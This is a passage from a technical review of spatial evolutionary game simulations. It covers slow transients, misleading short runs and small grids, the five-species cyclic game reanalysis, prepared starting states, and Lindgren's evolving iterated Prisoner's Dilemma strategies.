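The front equation used for tit-for-tat shows roughly how long a zone can last. When neither strategy has the advantage, the edge of a disc of radius R retreats at a speed of D/R, so the disc lasts R²/(2D) generations. With D = 0.5, a disc with a radius of 10 sites lasts 100 generations, and one with a radius of 100 lasts 10,000. A slight advantage for one strategy makes little difference until the zones outgrow the critical radius.

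Straight borders have no curvature, so they can stop the process. Szabó and Borsos report earlier work in which about a third of noiseless runs on a square lattice ended in stripes, most often two. With a little noise, a player on a straight border sometimes switches strategy, but it usually switches back before a neighbour joins it. The stripes then last until two borders happen to meet.

Zones of three equally good strategies also merge at the square-root rate. But if each strategy slightly beats the next in a cycle, rotating spirals stop the merging, and the zones settle at a size inversely proportional to the strength of the cycle. A small change in the payoffs can therefore turn slow merging into lasting coexistence.

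Merging is slower still when two strategies score exactly the same everywhere and players copy their neighbours. A player on a bulge then has no reason to prefer either strategy and copies a random neighbour, as in the voter model. Borders become ragged instead of straightening. When curved borders straighten, the number of neighbouring pairs with different strategies halves each time the elapsed time quadruples. In the voter model on a square lattice, halving that number eventually requires roughly squaring the elapsed time.

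In *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) simulated a public goods game in which some cooperators, called moralists, paid to fine defectors, while ordinary cooperators did not. The two kinds of cooperator formed separate clusters among the defectors. Moralists competed better against defectors, so they took over the areas that ordinary cooperators lost. If the fines were high enough relative to what they cost the moralists, the defectors eventually died out.

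Once the defectors had vanished, moralists had nobody left to punish, so they earned the same as ordinary cooperators. The two seemed to coexist stably, and only extremely long runs showed their zones merging. Moralists won because they were in the majority when the defectors vanished. In the voter model, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its current share, so the majority is likely to win but not certain to. If moralists held 80% of the sites, ordinary cooperators would still win one time in five.

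Rare mutations shortened the wait considerably because they kept producing new defectors, against whom moralists again had the advantage. The extreme slowness therefore requires the two strategies to score exactly the same. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators do so once all defectors are gone, as long as nobody makes mistakes.

### Pockets on uneven grids

A losing strategy can survive in parts of the grid that permanently suit it better than the rest, long after it has vanished elsewhere. Amaral and de Oliveira gave every player its own payoffs, each shifted at the start by a random amount of up to 0.3 in either direction and then left unchanged. They otherwise used the same model as on their uniform lattice.

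Cooperators now persisted at a steady share up to a temptation b of about 1.18, instead of 1.0356. Over a range of b above that, they declined as a power of time rather than exponentially, and faster at higher b. With shifts of up to 0.6, this range began near 1.35. Defectors showed the same slow decline when b was low, below about 0.87 with the smaller shifts.

Physicists call such a range a Griffiths phase, after Robert Griffiths, who described a similar effect in diluted magnets in 1969. The power law comes from two opposing exponentials. Large favourable pockets are rare, and their number falls as e^(−cs) with their size s. But the strategy survives in a pocket for a time that grows as e^(as). At time t, only pockets larger than (ln t)/a still contain it, so the number left is proportional to

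$$e^{-c(\ln t)/a} = t^{-c/a}.$$

Suppose that a pocket with ten extra sites is half as common, but the losing strategy survives in it ten times as long. The number of occupied pockets then halves with every tenfold increase in time, so it falls to about a thousandth of its initial value after a ten-billion-fold increase.

Droz, Szwabiński and Szabó (2008), in *Motion of influential players can support cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same kind of decline with uneven influence instead of uneven payoffs. In their model, each player has 24 neighbours, and 2% of players are influential while the rest are much less likely to pass on their strategies. Neighbours soon copy an influential player, so influential cooperators score well and influential defectors score badly. On a lattice of 1800×1800 sites, with ordinary players 500 times less influential, the share of cooperators levelled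 off at b = 1.4 but fell as a power of time at values between 1.45 and 1.51. Droz and colleagues attribute the slow decline to pockets, but they lacked the computing power to confirm this fully.

Pockets delay extinction only if they stay in place. When Droz and colleagues let a tenth of the influential players swap places with a neighbour in each step, the favourable places kept shifting, and over long times the lattice behaved like a uniform one. The swaps also changed which strategy won. With ordinary players 1,000 times less influential and b = 1.25, influential cooperators converted the influential defectors they met, and cooperation spread to the whole lattice. Amaral and de Oliveira likewise saw no sign of a Griffiths phase in preliminary runs where the payoff shifts varied over time.

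### What a larger grid changes

These delays depend differently on lattice size. The table gives the time, in Monte Carlo steps, until the last player with the losing strategy disappears from a square lattice of N sites. It also gives that strategy's share on an infinite lattice. The two rows on merging zones assume that each strategy starts with half the sites.

| Situation | Share on an infinite lattice | Time to extinction on N sites grows as |
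|---|---|---|
| Uniform lattice, past the threshold | falls exponentially | ln N |
| Uniform lattice, exactly at the threshold | falls as a power of time | N to the power 0.88 |
| Zones with borders that straighten | stays at one half, in ever larger zones | N, unless stripes freeze |
| Zones of equally good strategies | stays at one half, in ever larger zones | N ln N |
| Uneven lattice with fixed pockets | falls as a power of time | a power of N that depends on the payoffs |
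| Stable coexistence | stays constant | an exponential in N |

Past the threshold, the relaxation time does not depend on the size of the lattice. A larger lattice has more colonies to lose, but this adds only a little to the total time. The slow decline on an uneven lattice also follows the same curve at any size. Amaral and de Oliveira got nearly identical results on lattices from just over 100 to 1,000 sites wide. Final extinction comes later on a larger lattice because its largest pocket is larger. In the example above, where ten extra sites halve the number of pockets, the time to extinction grows roughly as N to the power 3.3.

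Merging is different because neither strategy needs to lose any of its total share on an infinite lattice. Any given neighbourhood becomes uniform, but one strategy disappears altogether only on a finite lattice. The wait for this grows without limit as the lattice gets larger, though far more slowly than it does for a stable mixture. The wait also grows extremely fast with size under the deterministic chaos in Nowak and May's model, even though chance plays no part.

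One kind of delay becomes shorter on a larger lattice. Under rules that let players occasionally pick a strategy without copying it, an inferior strategy can occupy the whole lattice until chance produces a cluster of the better one that is large enough to spread. Szabó and Borsos note that this can take an extremely long time when noise is low. Doubling the number of sites doubles the number of places where such a cluster can appear, which halves the average wait for the first one.

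Whether a strategy counts as surviving depends on whether time or lattice size goes to infinity first. Lütz and colleagues define the long-run shares in their four-species model by taking lattice size to infinity first, then time. If time went to infinity first, every finite lattice would eventually lose at least one species.

To tell a slow transient from true coexistence, a modeller can run the same model on several lattice sizes and compare the declining strategy's share over time. In a transient near a threshold or on an uneven lattice, the share keeps falling along the same curve at every size. In true coexistence, it levels off at the same value on all but the smallest lattices. When zones are merging, the total share may hardly change for a long time, so a better measure is the number of neighbouring pairs with different strategies, which keeps falling until the zones have merged.

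Strategies appear to coexist until shortly before a rare random extinction. The losing strategy's share fluctuates around a steady value and then collapses, at a time that varies widely from run to run. The risk of extinction is about the same in every generation, so a long stable period does not make extinction more likely. In the mixture of 20 players above, the risk is just under 1% per generation.

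A very low share doesn't show that a strategy is losing either. Lütz and colleagues also modelled their four species with equations that track pairs of neighbouring sites. When the extra contests succeeded 45% of the time, one species fell almost to zero while the other three cycled, but it later grew again and rejoined them. In a finite population, chance would probably have eliminated it at the low point.

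## How short runs and small grids mislead

Researchers have sometimes stopped a simulation during such a slow decline and published the result as the final state. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues reported how many species survive in a five-species version of rock-paper-scissors, counting those left after 100,000 Monte Carlo steps. Cliff (2024), in *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games*, wrote a new program from their description and got very similar results, but several of the features they had singled out faded away when the runs continued.

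### Five species, run for longer

Zhong and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, in which each of five species beats two others and loses to two. Individuals kill, breed and swap places as in Reichenbach and colleagues' model. Zhong and colleagues deleted one, two, three or four of the game's ten relations, so that some pairs of species no longer fought, and ran each version 500 times at each level of mobility. They called the outcome at 100,000 steps "asymptotic", which means that it should hold as time goes to infinity.

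Cliff used a 200×200 grid whose edges do not wrap round, with 200 runs for most settings. He defines mobility M as ε/(2N), so a given M means a swap rate four times as high as in Reichenbach and colleagues' formula. His results matched the originals best after 170,000 steps, not 100,000. He suspects that the original program avoided picking empty sites, where often nothing can happen, and so had more events per step. If so, the length of a step can differ between programs written from the same description.

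| Relations deleted | Feature in the short runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | four species coexist in some runs | none left after about 500,000 steps |
| Two (one of two versions) | four species coexist in some runs | none left after about 700,000 steps |
| Three (one of two versions) | five species coexist in over 20% of runs near M = 2×10⁻⁶ | almost none left after 10 million steps |
| Four | five species coexist, most often near M = 2×10⁻⁶ | little change after 10 million steps |

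In the version with two deletions, at M = 10⁻⁷, every run lost its first species between about step 150 and step 1,000. Some runs lost a second species soon after step 3,000, but the slowest took until about step 700,000. At step 170,000, a fifth of the runs still had four species, and these runs produced the mistaken four-species outcome in the published graph.

Zhong and colleagues proposed that all five species coexist with three deletions because the two remaining three-species loops share only one member. This may help to explain why five species last so long in this version, but their coexistence isn't permanent. Runs with all five species were only slightly rarer after a million steps, and took 10 million to nearly disappear. Cliff projects, but has not shown, that they will be gone by about 100 million.

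Zhong and colleagues did not show any runs of the game with all ten relations. Cliff ran it and found that it too was far from settled at 100,000 steps. Given enough time, it ended in essentially the same states as the versions with one, two or three relations deleted, with three species surviving at low mobility and one or two at high mobility. He concludes that these deletions affect how long the game takes to settle but hardly affect its final state.

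### A flat line is weak evidence

In the unaltered game at M = 6.3×10⁻⁴, the share of runs with three surviving species stayed near 25% from step 40,000 to step 1,000,000, and then fell steadily. A careful modeller who compared the share at 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps would have seen no change and stopped the runs before the decline.

A constant risk of extinction can produce such a curve by itself. Suppose runs lose a species at random after an average wait of 10 million steps. Then 99% still have all their species after 100,000 steps and 90% after a million, but only 37% after 10 million and 5% after 30 million. On a logarithmic time axis, this looks like a long calm followed by a collapse. Cliff suspects instead that the grid changes gradually during the calm until it reaches a tipping point. The early extinctions fit his idea better than they fit a constant risk, because every run had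 its first extinction within the same short period.

The behaviour of the version with four deletions remains unexplained. In Cliff's longest runs, the share of runs that still had all five species stayed level from step 30,000 until step 1.5 million in one case and 6 million in another, then began to fall. He guesses that the share will reach zero, but checking would take 100 million steps or even a billion.

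Even if he is right, nobody has explained why runs that end with one or two species become rarer and then more common again as mobility rises. About 60% of runs end this way at M = 10⁻⁷, almost none at 10⁻⁵, and all at 10⁻⁴. When the only two species left don't fight each other, the result is final, because no individual dies and so no site becomes empty for breeding.

### What the longer runs leave open

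Cliff corrected the run length but kept the grid at 200×200, so his results show end states only for that size. He attributes the extinctions in the unaltered game to the small grid. Sinadjan ran the unaltered game at M = 10⁻⁶ on two grid sizes. After 100,000 steps, only three species remained on the 200×200 grid, while large spirals had formed on the 3,200×3,200 grid.

These runs differed in more than size, because keeping M fixed on the larger grid makes individuals swap places 256 times as often. The spirals also might not last, since 100,000 steps is the same run length that misled Zhong and colleagues.

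The conclusion that deletions affect only timing also has limits. Cliff notes that other deletions, which Zhong and colleagues did not study, cause no extinctions for as long as he ran the simulations. He adds that a seemingly minor change to the program's basic step makes extinctions much rarer in all the altered games. So the list of survivors may depend on programming details as well as on run length and grid size.

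Zhong and colleagues' figures still usefully describe the first 100,000 steps, and a real population's environment might change before it gets any further. But they were wrong to present a transient as the end state, and to attribute it to the deletions without checking what happens in the game when nothing is deleted.

### Patterns that need room to form

With two strategies, chance extinction on a small grid is fairly easy to spot. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017), a review of this kind of simulation, describes a different problem that arises with three.

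Some strategies can survive only as part of a group, such as three that invade one another in a cycle. Perc and colleagues use the term "subsystem solution" for any pattern that a subset of the strategies can sustain on its own. Under pure imitation, each of these patterns is also a possible end state of the full game. Three strategies have seven non-empty subsets, four have 15 and five have 31, although many subsets cannot sustain a pattern that includes all their members.

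These patterns take different amounts of time to form. A random start gives every strategy the same number of sites, which authors often justify as giving each an equal chance. Perc and colleagues call this a misconception. A group that takes a long time to organise can lose one of its member strategies before it forms, and on a small grid it probably will. On a very large grid, the group is likely to form somewhere and can then spread.

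*Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) gives an example. In its public goods game, each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Cooperators pay 1 into each group's pool, which is then multiplied by a factor r, set here to 2. Pool-punishers also cooperate, and pay an extra 0.1 per group towards punishment, even when there is no one to punish. A defector pays a fine of 0.79 in every group that contains at least one punisher. Players copy one another under the Fermi rule, one at a time.

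On a 390×390 grid with a random start, punishers held every site after 1,000 steps. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc then started the same game from large blocks of each strategy, arranged so that every pair of strategies shared a border, and all three survived. Cooperators spread into punishers because they avoid the cost of punishing, punishers spread into defectors, and defectors spread into cooperators. When they placed the two end states side by side, the three-strategy pattern took over the punishers' territory within 1,600 steps.

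The random start failed because the cooperators died out too soon. If the defectors had vanished first, the cooperators would have replaced the punishers.

For these payoffs, a random start gives the right answer only on grids more than about 1,500 sites wide. A 1,500×1,500 grid has nearly 15 times as many sites as a 390×390 grid. If the three-strategy pattern had a 10% chance of starting somewhere on the smaller grid, it would have about a 79% chance on the larger one, assuming distant parts of the grid are independent.

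Using a larger grid does not always solve the problem in practice. With r = 3.5, Szolnoki and colleagues found another loop in which defectors, cooperators and a mixture of defectors and punishers displace one another. It rarely emerged from a random start, even on grids more than 5,000 sites wide, because the cooperators usually died out quickly and left the mixture. The mixture looked stable until the researchers inserted a block of cooperators, for example 10×10 sites.

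### Letting finished patterns compete

The remedy is to give every pattern time to form before any of them compete. Perc and colleagues recommend this procedure:

1. Find the patterns that each subset of strategies can sustain alone.
2. Divide a large grid into rectangles and fill each with a random mixture of the strategies that make up one pattern.
3. Forbid copying across the borders until the strategy shares and the look of each region have settled.
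4. Open the borders and watch which way they move. The pattern that displaces the others is the stable solution of the full game.

This is Hofbauer's idea of spatial dominance applied to whole patterns, each of which would last indefinitely on a large grid of its own.

One example comes from a public goods game with tolerant players, who put up with a limited number of defectors. Half of a 2,400×2,400 grid held defectors, cooperators and loners, and the other half held defectors, cooperators and two kinds of tolerant player. After 20,000 steps the researchers opened the border between the halves. The pattern with loners won when the multiplication factor r was 2.80, but the pattern with tolerant players won when r was 2.81. The grids at these two values had looked alike until the border opened, so studying either pattern alone would not have revealed the change in winner.

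Each region must be large enough for its own pattern, because when three strategies beat one another in a cycle and their frequencies swing widely, one can die out in a small region. There may also be no overall winner when the patterns are tested two at a time. In the r = 3.5 game, defectors, cooperators and the defector–punisher mixture beat one another in a cycle, and the outcome is a new pattern that contains all of them. It is therefore safer to include every kind of border between patterns on the same grid.

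A contest of this kind identifies the pattern that would prevail on an unlimited grid, where every pattern that can form does form somewhere. A run from a random start on the 390×390 grid correctly shows what a community of 152,100 players would do from such a start. The result becomes an artefact when its author presents it as the outcome of the game in general. Perc and colleagues also call random starts "perhaps the most unnatural way to study human cooperation", because movements usually begin locally among like-minded people.

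### Punishers who barely survive

The same problem can reverse a conclusion about whether cooperation survives. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, model four strategies: cooperators who don't punish, defectors who don't punish, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators. At r = 3, cooperators can't survive against defectors without punishment, and when only the two punishing strategies are present, the punishing defectors always win.

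Szolnoki and Perc started an 800×800 grid with a random mixture of all four strategies. Both kinds of cooperator nearly vanished. One small cluster of punishing cooperators happened to survive inside a zone of ordinary defectors, and after 6,000 steps its descendants occupied the whole grid.

The ordinary defectors around the cluster had shielded it. In this run, punishing lowers a player's payoff by up to 0.36 per group, in proportion to the number of cooperators in the group, so a punishing defector with one cooperator in its group loses 0.09. An ordinary defector in the same place avoids this loss and scores higher. Ordinary defectors therefore spread into punishing defectors wherever cooperators are near, and the punishing cooperators follow by spreading into the ordinary defectors. In a separate test on a 200×200 grid, a small cluster surrounded by a thin layer of ordinary defectors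 grew, while a much larger cluster without the layer shrank.

On a smaller grid the lucky cluster would probably not have existed, and only the two kinds of defector would have remained. They score the same when nobody cooperates, so their zones would have merged slowly, as in the voter model. An earlier study found that the outcome depended strongly on the starting shares, which Szolnoki and Perc attribute to that study's grid being too small.

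Their grids ranged from 400 to 6,000 sites on a side, and their runs from 10,000 to a million steps. They used the larger grids and longer runs near thresholds and where the patterns were large. For some payoffs, even a grid 6,000 sites wide was too small for a random start. When they started from blocks instead, they could show one of the difficult patterns, a loop of punishing cooperators and both kinds of defector, on a grid only 100 sites wide.

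It is much easier to show that a pattern can persist than to measure it. In this loop, ordinary defectors hold only a tiny share of the sites at some payoffs, and they would soon die out on a small grid. Szolnoki and Perc used a grid 5,400 sites wide to measure the shares.

Few projects have enough computing time to combine a large grid, long runs and many repetitions. On Sinadjan's graphics processor, 100,000 steps on a 3,200×3,200 grid took about 70 minutes. At that speed, a run of 10 million steps would take almost five days, and 200 such runs would take more than two and a half years. Prepared starts save much of this time because they remove the wait for a rare cluster to form by chance.

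### Random mixtures and blocks compared

Starting from a prepared initial state can also shift a threshold. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) compares how high the basic fine must be, under two rules for adjusting punishment, before defectors stop dominating the grid. Ordinary cooperators, defectors and conventional punishers, who always charge the same fine, share the grid with punishers who sometimes double both the fine and its cost to themselves. These punishers do so in groups where at least half the members cooperate in Model 1, and in groups where fewer than half do in Model 2.

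They tested three starts on a 1,200×1,200 grid, with 30 runs of 100,000 steps at each fine:

| Start | Critical fine, Model 1 | Critical fine, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Random mixture, with rare mutations | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Blocks of 20×20 sites, one strategy each | no shift reported | 0.51 |

Model 1 needed the lower fine from every starting arrangement, so the ranking did not depend on which one was used. The size of its advantage is less certain. It is about 15% from a random mixture and, if Model 1's threshold stays at 0.46, about 10% from blocks. However, the caption to the paper's graph gives thresholds of 0.46 and 0.54 for all three starts.

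Lee and colleagues treat the random start as the reliable one because runs with mutations agreed with it. Mutations can bring back strategies that vanished by accident, but here each one changes a single player. With the punishment cost of 0.4 and r of 2.5 in these runs, a lone conventional punisher among defectors scores −10.5 while the defectors next to it score about zero, so it has almost no chance of being copied. Rare mutations therefore can't easily produce the clusters that the blocks provide from the start.

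Both random starts may have missed the same pattern. If so, the correct threshold for Model 2 on an unlimited grid would be nearer 0.51. A border contest could settle this, for example by placing the end state reached from the blocks next to a zone of defectors at a fine of 0.52 and seeing which advances.

### A checklist

These cases suggest some checks for anyone running such a simulation or reading about one:

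- **Run length.** Plot the outcome against time on a logarithmic axis, extend the run at least tenfold, and give the run length with the result. Even a tenfold extension would have missed the late decline in the unaltered five-species game.
- **Baseline.** Run the unmodified game for as long as the modified one before crediting the modification with an effect.
- **Grid size.** Repeat the runs on larger grids. If individuals move, say whether the swap rate or the mobility M stayed fixed.
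- **Starting state.** With three or more strategies, try blocks as well as a random mixture. If the end states differ, let them meet along a border.
- **Reintroduction.** After a strategy has vanished, put back a compact block of it. Single mutants may be too weak a test.
- **Repetitions.** Report how many runs ended in each state, not only the average. If an outcome never occurs in 200 runs, its true probability could still be as high as about 1.5%.
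- **Full description.** State the grid size, the run length, the treatment of edges and empty sites, and the number of runs for every graph. Sinadjan reproduced the broad survival maps of a 2023 study of eight species but not its survival curve for one of them. The curve changed with grid size and run length, and the study had not said how long its runs lasted for that graph.

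## Long stability and sudden change among evolving strategies

Most of the simulations above start with a fixed list of strategies, which can spread, retreat or die out, but no new ones appear. If mutation keeps introducing new strategies, a population can stay almost the same for thousands of generations before its dominant strategies are replaced within a few dozen. The best-known model of this kind, published by the physicist Kristian Lindgren in 1991 as *Evolutionary Phenomena in Simple Dynamics*, has no lattice.

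### Strategies that can grow longer memories

The economist W. Brian Arthur summarizes the design in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, an introduction to the paper's reprint. The number of players is fixed, and every strategy plays every other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Strategies that score well replicate, and those that score badly disappear. Players occasionally make mistakes, and mutation occasionally changes a strategy or lengthens its memory.

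Lindgren wrote each strategy as a row of digits, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A player who remembers only the opponent's last move needs two digits, the first for the reply to defection and the second for the reply to cooperation. Always defecting is then 00, always cooperating is 11 and tit-for-tat is 01. The strategy 10 reverses tit-for-tat by cooperating after defection and defecting after cooperation. A player who also remembers its own last move needs four digits, which allows 16 strategies. Remembering four moves allows 65,536 strategies.

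Mutation can flip a digit, cut a code in half or double it. Doubling turns 01 into 0101, which plays exactly like tit-for-tat, but later flips can make its reply depend on its own last move.

### From calm to burst

Lindgren used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, endless matches and a 1% chance of a mistake in each move. The table gives the average score per round when mistakes are rare. It includes one four-digit strategy, 1001, known as win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and otherwise changes it.

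| Player | Against 11 (cooperator) | Against 00 (defector) | Against 01 (tit-for-tat) | Against 10 (its opposite) | Against 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 00 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 01 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1001 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

Two tit-for-tat players earn only 2.25 because in an endless match their mistakes lead them through all four outcomes equally often.

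The run starts with equal numbers of the four two-digit strategies. Defectors spread first because they average 3 points, while unconditional cooperators average 1.5. As the strategies they exploit die out, defectors meet mostly each other, and tit-for-tat gains on them. The population then settles into its first stable period, a mixture of tit-for-tat and its opposite, which both score 2.25 against either one. This mixture can keep out the other two strategies only if tit-for-tat makes up between 69% and 75% of it. Below 69%, defectors can exploit tit-for-tat's opposite, and above 75%, unconditional cooperators score more than 2.25.

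Strategies with longer memory end this stability. Win-stay, lose-shift also earns 2.25 against both residents, but it earns 3 against itself, because two such players return to mutual cooperation two rounds after a mistake. Producing it takes a doubling and two further mutations, because its code, 1001, is two flips away from 0101.

Even then, nothing seems to happen for a long time. A lone newcomer never meets its own kind, so it scores no more than the residents and will probably vanish by chance. When newcomers make up a share s of the population, they outscore the residents by about 0.7s points, and their share grows in proportion to s²(1−s). If the replicator equation held from the first newcomer in a population of 1,000, about half the time needed to reach 99% would pass before there were two newcomers. The rise from 10% to 90% would take just over 1% of the time. A process that follows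 the same rule throughout can therefore look like a long calm followed by a burst.

Win-stay, lose-shift is also vulnerable, because it cooperates with a permanent defector every other round. The defector therefore averages 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. With a 1% mistake rate, the defector earns 2.985 while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2.951 each, and this small difference is enough for defectors to invade.

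Lindgren's run ends with a strategy that remembers four moves, 1001000100011001. After a mistake, two such players both defect for two rounds and then cooperate again. Their average payoff is still about 2.9, but a permanent defector now meets cooperation only once every three rounds and averages about 2.3. Earlier stable periods ended because a mutant could either exploit the residents or cooperate better with its own kind. No reachable mutant could do either against this strategy.

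### Is it only rare mutation, or chance?

A single run might be unrepresentative, and rare mutation alone makes long stable periods likely. If one in 100,000 newborns in a population of 1,000 is a mutant, and the descendants of one mutant in 50 replace the residents, replacements are 5,000 generations apart on average, while each may take only a few dozen generations.

In *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games* (1998), Tad Shannon tested how general the pattern is by measuring evolutionary activity and how concentrated the population was. He found punctuated equilibria across a wide region of the model's parameters, but they disappeared when he removed adaptation.

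One of his controls was a neutral version of the model, in which strategies are born, mutate and die out but payoffs make no difference. This shows what random drift does by itself. Rechtsteiner and Bedau use a neutral model in the same way in *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, to measure how much of the activity in another simulation is due to adaptation. The comparison is needed because a strategy can become common by luck. But drift is slow even when it makes a strategy common, so it produces gradual change rather than bursts.

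Shannon also described a population as moving through the space of possible codes, and used this picture to sort the bursts into types. The picture is useful because, as in Lindgren's doublings, a population can move from 01 to 0101 without any visible change in behaviour, and later mutations can then produce new strategies.

Long calms and sudden change can therefore occur without a lattice, local interaction or even the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Punctuated equilibria and 1/f noise in a biological coevolution model* reports them in a model with a low mutation rate and randomly chosen interactions between species. Anyone who sees the pattern on a lattice would need to run the same strategies without the lattice before attributing the pattern to space.

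### The same strategies on a lattice

A lattice does not produce new strategies by itself. *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* simulates cooperators, defectors, tit-for-tat and random players on a lattice, and without mistakes most runs stop changing after a few tens of iterations. But the lattice can determine which newcomers succeed, because a newcomer's offspring settle next to one another.

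In *Evolutionary dynamics of spatial games*, Lindgren and Nordahl (1994) placed evolving strategies on a lattice. Lindgren (1996) then compared several versions of the model, some spatial and some not, including one in which the game has a fixed, known number of rounds.

In that game, the only Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) is for everyone to defect from the start. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. Cooperating in the round before therefore brings no later benefit, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lindgren found that evolution on a lattice usually avoids this state.

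A calculation suggests why. Suppose each player cooperates up to a certain round and then defects, or defects as soon as the opponent has. A player who stops cooperating at round k−1 scores higher than one who stops at round k, by the same margin as a defector over a cooperator in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In a well-mixed population, defection therefore starts earlier, one round at a time, until nobody cooperates.

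On a lattice with eight neighbours, a player on a straight edge has five neighbours of its own kind and three of the other. If one side cooperates for k rounds and the other for only j, the longer cooperators score more along the edge when

$$5(k-j)(R-P) > 3(T-S).$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this holds whenever they cooperate for at least two more rounds. Defection can still shift one round earlier, but the earlier it starts, the more easily a cluster of longer cooperators can reverse the shift. Such a cluster has to arise first and be large enough to start a front.

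Populations can also escape this equilibrium without spatial structure. In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) studied the same game in an infinite well-mixed population with constant mutation. With only the strategies above, they proved that universal defection is stable if the mutation rate is low enough. They then added "Convincers", who cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the opponent does, and "Followers", who defect at first but respond to an opponent who cooperates. Defection from the start is still the only equilibrium behaviour, but for many payoffs the population now cycles, even at very small mutation rates.

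Followers matter because they score exactly as much as defectors in a population of defectors, so selection doesn't remove them. In an example with R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.5 and P = 0.2, Followers would cooperate until round five and Convincers stop after round four. Over the first five rounds against a Follower, a Convincer earns 4.5, while a defector earns 1. Against a defector, the Convincer earns 0.4 less than a defector would, because it cooperates twice without return. Convincers therefore spread once Followers make up just over 10% of the population.

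Lindgren and Verendel call some equilibria in such models artefacts of the modeller's choice of strategies. A ten-round game has about 10³⁰⁸ possible strategies, so every model leaves out nearly all of them. The lattice result is therefore evidence that space can break up universal defection, but it doesn't show that space is necessary.

### Switches that begin with a chance cluster

Space has a clearer effect on how long stable periods last. In a coordination game such as the Stag Hunt, each of two strategies is the better reply to itself. A population using either one keeps using it until enough players happen to switch at about the same time. The average time until this happens is the state's lifetime.

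*Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (Ohtsuki and Kato, 2014) calculates how long a population stays in each of the two states of a bistable game, with and without space. Players compare payoffs with a random partner and are more likely to copy a higher scorer, and a small mutation rate keeps both strategies present. Without space, the lifetimes of both states grow exponentially with the number of players, because the whole population has to reach the tipping point together.

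In the spatial version, the players live in a ring of patches, and neighbouring patches swap individuals. If the ring is short, it behaves like a mixed population and both lifetimes grow exponentially with its length. Above a threshold length, the two states part company:

- The risk-dominant state, whose strategy earns more in a 50:50 mix, keeps an exponentially growing lifetime. A small cluster of the other strategy shrinks, so nearly the whole ring has to change by chance.
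- The lifetime of the other state levels off. A cluster of about the threshold length is enough, and once it exists, its two fronts convert the rest of the ring.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the payoffs that a player loses by deviating alone from each of the two states. When mutation is rare, the threshold is approximately

$$L_c = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{1}{w}\left(\frac{1}{g_1}+\frac{1}{g_2}\right)},$$

where w measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. To convert L_c into patches, one multiplies it by the square root of the swap rate divided by the rate of revision. With g₁ = 0.4, g₂ = 1 and w = 0.8, the formula gives 13.1 and the full calculation 13.5. At w = 0.1 it gives 37, well short of the true 50, because it ignores mutation, which matters more when selection is weak.

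So and colleagues tested this account in simulations with 40 players per patch, where the threshold was about 71 patches. A ring of 35 patches changed state almost uniformly, while in a ring of 140 the change began in one small region and spread.

They compare their result with earlier work by the economist Glenn Ellison, whose players also have fixed places, but one to a place rather than 40 to a patch. In a simple version, 100 players stand in a circle, and each chooses the better reply to its two neighbours but makes a mistake 1% of the time. Two adjacent players who switch to the risk-dominant strategy by mistake have reason to keep it, because half of each one's neighbours now use it. The players on either side have the same reason to join them. Such a pair appears about once every 100 periods. If everyone instead responded to the whole population, and the strategy were the better reply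 only when more than a third of players used it, 34 players would have to make the mistake in the same period. The chance of that is less than one in 10⁴⁰ per period.

The levelling-off should survive a change of imitation rule, since it depends only on the existence of a critical cluster. But the calculation is for a ring, and So and colleagues leave two-dimensional lattices for future work. It also gives only the exponent of the lifetime, so it does not show that a first cluster appears sooner on a longer ring. With unequal mutation rates, the state that lasts longer on a small ring can be the shorter-lived one on a large ring.

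Whether a graph of the whole lattice looks punctuated also depends on the lattice's size. Suppose a cluster that can spread appears once per billion sites per generation, and its front moves 0.18 sites per generation, about the speed of tit-for-tat in ten-round matches. On a 100×100 grid, such a cluster appears on average every 100,000 generations, and a front from the centre reaches the edges in about 280. On a 2,000×2,000 grid, one appears every 250 generations on average, but a front from the centre takes more than 5,000 to reach the edges, so about twenty more clusters start before the first has finished spreading. Any single neighbourhood still changes quickly after a long calm, but the spreading strategy's total across the lattice rises smoothly.

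### How mutation sets the length of a calm

Mutation supplies the strategies that end a long stable period, so a modeller's assumptions about mutation can determine the whole pattern of stability and change. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak modelled a finite, well-mixed population of permanent defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, with a small deduction from the payoffs of tit-for-tat players. Universal defection is the only strict equilibrium, a state in which any player who switches strategy alone does worse. Yet the population cycles from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, and it can spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat.

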